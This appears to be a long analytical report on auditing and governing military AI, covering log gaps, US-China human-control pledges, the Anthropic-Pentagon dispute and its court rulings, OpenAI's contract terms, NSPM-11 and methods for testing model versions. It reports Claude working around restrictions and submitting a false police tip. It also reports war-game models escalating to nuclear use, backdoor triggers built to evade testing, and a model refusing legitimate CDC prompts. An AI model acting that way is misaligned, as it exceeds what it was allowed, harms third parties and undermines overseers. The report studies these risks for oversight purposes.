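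Auditors may struggle to get data even when they have a legal right to it. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes Air Force officials who had trouble getting timely access to data on the T-7A, a new training jet, and transferring large files under cybersecurity rules. Auditors who traced a wrong label back to a data platform could also find it hard to tell whether the error began in the source system or on the way, if the connections between them lacked required controls. MeriTalk reports that an inspector general's audit found such controls missing on the connections between Advana, a Pentagon data platform, and the 437 systems that feed it.

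A missing log does the most lasting damage because nobody can recover a video frame that the unit never saved, whereas secrets can be declassified and contracts renegotiated. Auditors should treat the absence of a required log as a finding in itself. Otherwise, a unit that keeps poor records will look better than one that documents its mistakes. For the vehicle aid, auditors should make the cautious assumption that the catch rate was zero in any period without review records.

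### Promises between states

Auditing a rival's system is harder still. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

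Bessent's wording contains two different promises. In the longer quotation in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), he first promises human involvement in "any military decisions", then says that superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first promise would cover a single drone choosing a single truck, but the second might not. "Involved" is also vague, because a commander who picks the area and hour of an attack is involved even if the weapon then selects every target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

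Even a precise promise would be hard to check. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, and inspectors can count the missiles inside them. But a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, because the only difference may be a single setting. Inspecting the software would not show whether it was changed afterward. Logs would be better evidence, but they would also reveal what the force was looking for, how well its sensors worked and where its software failed, so neither army is likely to give them to the other.

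Each side could check the other's decision logs to a limited extent without seeing them in full. The two sides would exchange daily fingerprints of their logs, which reveal nothing about the contents. After a disputed strike, the attacker could disclose the entries for that attack, and the other side could confirm that nobody had altered them since the fingerprint arrived. This would not prove that the entries were accurate when written, that the attacker had logged every weapon, or that the person who pressed "approve" had looked at the target.

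## What changes when a company supplies a general-purpose model?

An auditor can check the vehicle aid's marks one at a time, because each vehicle was either military or not. Suppose the same headquarters gives a staff officer a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and writes a response to whatever a user asks. The officer gives it 40 intelligence reports and asks for a one-page summary and three ways to cut an enemy supply route. A patrol can't later establish which summary was correct. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI currently excludes such models, and the company that trained the model did not train it for this headquarters.

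### Open-ended tasks and uncertain scores

The vehicle aid's operating domain is a list of conditions such as terrain, light and camera angle. A language model's domain would also have to cover tasks, languages and types of document, and an officer may still give it a task that isn't on the list. Good results on summaries are weak evidence of how well the model will handle attack plans.

Scoring is difficult even for a single task. Suppose two experienced officers each grade the same 100 summaries. The first accepts 85 and the second accepts 80. They agree on accepting 72 and rejecting seven, and disagree about the other 21. The error rate is 7% if both officers must object for a summary to count as an error, and 28% if one objection is enough. Grading more summaries wouldn't narrow that gap, because it comes from the officers' different standards.

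Testers can avoid part of the problem by splitting each summary into factual claims and checking every claim against the reports. The resulting accuracy figure is easy to misread because it applies to claims, not summaries. A supplier could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, but if errors are independent and each summary contains 30 claims, about 26% of summaries will give the commander at least one wrong claim. Checking claims also misses omissions, because every claim in a summary can be true even if it leaves out a school beside the bridge that the reports mention.

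### Models that act

Some language models can also use tools, for example to search a database, send a message or fill in a form. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that the risk of mistaken judgements grows when such a model acts with little or no supervision. An officer can throw away a bad summary but may not be able to recall a message the model has already sent.

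Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that its model Claude took on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, a version called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

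That delay happened in the company's own work, where its staff could examine what the model had done. On a classified network they usually can't, so the military has to notice such actions itself. A unit that gives a model tools therefore needs a log of every action as well as every answer, and a list of actions that require a person's approval.

### The developer's assessment and the user's

A developer assesses whether a model is safe enough to offer to many customers under certain terms. A military user has to assess one specific use, such as summarising reports for people who plan strikes. Neither assessment can replace the other, because the developer knows more about how the model tends to fail, while the user knows what happens after a failure.

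The developer's assessment also relies on safeguards that may be missing after delivery. Judge Lin's order describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: training that makes the model follow human intentions more reliably, monitoring that can sometimes intervene in real time, and a policy that users agree to. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used a separate family of models called Claude Gov, which has only some of these protections.

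OpenAI describes a different arrangement in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs the safety software around them and has staff with security clearances involved. The developer's assumptions hold up differently in each case:

| What a developer may assume | Claude Gov | OpenAI's stated terms |
|---|---|---|
| It can see misuse | Anthropic cannot see prompts or the risk scores that the monitor records | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers that look for breaches |
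| Safeguards can intervene | The monitor cannot block an answer or change the model's behaviour | OpenAI keeps full discretion over its safety software |
| Users follow the usage policy | The policy is a contractual promise that Anthropic cannot enforce technically | Contract terms, backed by technical controls |
| Problems reach the developer | Anthropic depends on feedback and requests from the customer | Cleared OpenAI staff are "in the loop" |
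| It can withdraw a faulty version | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model | OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks its terms |

The two columns rely on different kinds of evidence. Most of the facts about Claude Gov come from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector. The government did not rebut the declaration and partly relied on it. The facts about OpenAI come from the company's own announcement, and no outside inspector has published a check of how the controls work on a classified network.

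A public risk report that counts monitoring as a safeguard overstates the protection on a network where the developer can't see the monitoring results. For Claude Gov, someone in the government would have to read the risk scores and act on them. The risk assessment should name that person or assume there is no monitoring.

Keeping every commercial safeguard in place would not solve the problem, because safeguards can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. After learning of the refusals, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A military model that refuses to discuss an enemy's chemical weapons could similarly fail medical staff. On a classified network, the developer would not learn of this unless a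 user reported it.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in a war game. Each model played the leaders of eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most unpredictable, which suggests that a military that removes this training should not assume that the developer's results still apply.

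Those models date from 2023 or earlier. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are newer but still older than the best available in December 2026. The models played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

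The 95% figure is a result from 21 games, not the probability that a model would start a nuclear war. All the games used a crisis that Payne had designed, and a model may act differently in a game than in a real crisis. Even if the 21 games were a random sample of such crises, the true share could be anywhere from about 76% to almost 100%. Staff officers mostly use models to summarise, plan and advise, and the games don't measure those tasks well.

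The deadline result is more useful to testers. The vehicle aid's input is the same whether or not the analyst is in a hurry, but a sentence about time pressure in a prompt can change a language model's advice. Testers should run the same problem with and without a deadline, with a friendly and a hostile description of the enemy, and with the options in a different order. If the recommended attack changes when only the order changes, the commander shouldn't give the recommendation much weight.

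### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

A dispute over who may set limits on such a model became public in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

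Anthropic argued against lethal autonomous warfare partly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It said that removing its limits on these uses would contradict its "deeply held values".

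The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a lawful tool. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later remarked that the threat to use the Act treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the threatened designation treated it as a danger.

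Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving some of them six months to phase the products out, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, an order the government later conceded had no statutory basis. The formal determination followed on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about draft contract language and said, "I think we are very close here."

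Michael argued in his assessment that AI models are vulnerable to manipulation and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also wrote that the company had sought an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, it was a serious practical problem, because a commander may not have time to call a company. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

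Another reason was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that identify it as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

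### Two designations, two rulings

The Pentagon used two laws, and Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that they are separate authorities. The laws define the risk differently, which explains much of the difference between the rulings:

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
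| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | In effect, yes | No |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |

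After the August ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The other designation was still in force, and the Pentagon had reaffirmed it on 3 June, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the remaining designation. He accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that motive did not matter. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes his conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised. Judge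 Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and subversion and was never meant to apply to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request.

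### Could a supplier sabotage an update?

By late March, the Pentagon had stopped arguing in the litigation that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. A deployed Claude model is static, and the company has no access to it. The Pentagon argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. Each Claude update is a completely new model, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. Judge Lin pointed out that the government's record did not explain why those tests would be inadequate.

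Testing a supplier's model is far better at finding accidental faults than sabotage, because no one has deliberately hidden the accidental faults from the testers. Suppose testers give a new model 30,000 ordinary prompts and find no failures. By the rule of three, no more than about one ordinary prompt in 10,000 should cause a failure. But a saboteur would choose a trigger that ordinary prompts don't contain, such as a particular code name combined with a particular date, so the test would be no evidence against sabotage.

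This weakness applies to every company that supplies a language model. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier, as a technology, than any other "black box" model, so the case against Anthropic came down to trust. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the best general argument for the Pentagon's side, that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. That risk is a better reason to control updates from all suppliers and have a replacement ready than to exclude one supplier for being open about its limits, since a saboteur would be more likely to sign whatever the Pentagon wanted.

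The Pentagon also had the simpler option of not buying a model that didn't meet its needs, as Anthropic's lawyer argued at the appeal hearing in May (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's preference for a clean break, because examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude would have caused delay and expense.

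### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement. The company has three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies.

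The contract's wording is narrower than the red line on weapons. It allows "all lawful purposes" and says the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". But Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve weapons that select and engage targets without an operator. Policy might not require human control of each attack by a weapon approved this way, so this sentence of the contract might not forbid the system from independently directing it.

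OpenAI relies on its deployment method to close the gap. It will not install its models on "edge" devices, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone's own computer, and it says that fully autonomous weapons would need this. The restriction rules out a drone that carries the model on board and keeps attacking after it loses its radio link. However, a drone with a working link could receive instructions from a model in a data centre, and protection would then depend on OpenAI's classifiers and staff detecting the use. Neither safeguard stops the model from summarising intelligence for a strike that a person approves, which may be the use that affects the most civilians.

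OpenAI also says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so that later changes will not weaken it. In the published wording, the testing requirement cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control includes no date. A court might accept OpenAI's reading, but a date there would have made the point much clearer.

On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added language to their agreement that bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

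OpenAI therefore accepted the contract term that Anthropic had refused, but kept more technical power over the deployed system than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's stated fear that a supplier could interfere during an operation. It fits better with the D.C. Circuit's explanation that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential.

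### The supplier clause in NSPM-11

In June 2026 the White House turned the Pentagon's concern into a general rule in NSPM-11, which also ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. National security agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing arrangements.

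The clause is ambiguous. In one of the two separate commentaries in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen takes the requirement for government knowledge and approval to cover disabling or degrading a system as well as modifying it. On that reading, a company could keep an emergency switch if the government had agreed to its use. On a stricter reading, approval matters only for modifications, and no company may have the power to disable a system at all. A supplier that runs its model from the cloud would struggle to comply with the stricter reading, because whoever runs a service can usually stop it.

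Limiting when a company can change or withdraw a model makes sense for reliability. A unit that has tested one version needs to know that it is still using that version, and a commander shouldn't lose a planning tool halfway through an operation because of a commercial disagreement. An unannounced update is dangerous even when the company means well. If a new version reads dates in a different order, an officer could send a convoy on the wrong day.

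The clause could delay safety fixes. The memorandum doesn't define "material", and if agencies treat every change to a safety classifier as a material modification, a company that discovers a method of tricking its model may have to wait for approval before blocking that method. A sensible definition would allow an urgent fix with immediate notice, provided that a full test follows and the old version is ready to restore.

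Outside checks could suffer too. OpenAI says it can verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, which requires it to monitor how people use the system and possibly to block some requests. The government could call this monitoring and blocking a safety measure or a capability to prevent use. The clause does not forbid a company from reporting a concern. But companies know that the Pentagon counted an executive's question about one operation against Anthropic and that agencies can end their contracts, so an employee who notices a dangerous pattern of errors may say nothing. The government can reduce this risk by giving suppliers a protected channel for reporting faults, separate from the officials who negotiate their contracts.

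### Testing each version

The memorandum requires agencies to approve model updates, but it also gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can adopt the newest models quickly. The D.C. Circuit saw the same tension when it wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". Test results still apply to a frozen version, but its known flaws remain and better models become available.

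A unit can speed up the decision by giving the old and new versions the same tasks. Suppose testers keep 1,000 secret tasks drawn from real staff work. The old version gets 80 wrong and the new one 60:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 900 | 20 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 40 |

Only the 60 tasks on which the versions differ help show which is better. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur about 1% of the time, so the new version is very probably better overall.

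An updated model that is better overall may still be worse for a particular job. If an update introduces 20 new errors and 15 of them involve the locations of hospitals, the unit should reject the update for strike planning but could accept it for personnel reports. An approval should therefore name the model version, its permitted tasks, and the instructions, documents and tools that the unit has connected to it. Even an unchanged model can give different answers if someone rewrites the standing instructions that accompany every prompt.

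Grading 1,000 answers from the new version of the model, at ten minutes each, takes one officer about 167 hours, or roughly four weeks. The unit can reuse the old version's grades only if it kept them and the standards haven't changed. Another language model could do some of the grading, but it may make the same mistakes as the tested model, so officers should grade a random sample themselves.

### Which remedies would help most?

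Government evaluations are the best way to learn how a model performs on military tasks, because they can use secret material and real users. NSPM-11 orders agencies to develop standard methods for testing and verifying AI, and calls for a plan that includes an AI test range. Nguyen argues that this brings assurance in-house and makes it a term of the contract, whereas the Biden administration had relied on voluntary testing through a civilian standards body. In-house testers don't depend on the supplier, but they work for a department that wants the model. The Pentagon is also short of Responsible AI staff, so it is doubtful that there will be enough testers to keep up.

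Company staff with security clearances bring knowledge that government testers lack. An engineer who has seen a model invent quotations in long documents will know to look for that in an intelligence summary. But the engineer's employer profits from the contract. A handful of people also can't watch thousands of users, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Cleared company staff are most useful when they can report faults to somebody other than the customer's programme manager.

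Giving auditors access would fill some gaps that neither the company nor the user has much reason to fill. For Claude Gov, the contract could let a cleared inspector read the risk scores that Anthropic cannot see and a sample of the prompts behind them. The inspector would check how often users asked for something outside the approved tasks and what anyone did about it. This would test whether the monitor was working, which the Pentagon might otherwise simply assume, without revealing operations to Anthropic. The inspector's right of access also has to be in the contract with the main contractor, since the Pentagon often gets Claude through another company's platform.

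Limits on use protect people even when testing was poor, provided the limits are enforced. Anthropic's two restrictions were only contractual, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. A military can enforce its own limits by controlling what the model connects to. A model with no connection to the strike system can't order a strike, but a rushed officer can still copy its plan into that system. A unit could start by giving the model read-only access to a few databases, test each further tool before adding it, and require a person to approve any action that affects the world outside the headquarters.

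Who should set the limits is partly a political question. Nguyen argues that the authority belongs with Congress, and a statute would have advantages over a company's policy or a secretary's memo because it would bind every supplier and survive a change of contract. But the developer can often know about flaws in a recent model that a legislature can't, such as a tendency to confuse two similar village names. The military's risk assessment should therefore include the developer's warnings as evidence, and an official who overrides a warning should have to record the test results that justified the decision.
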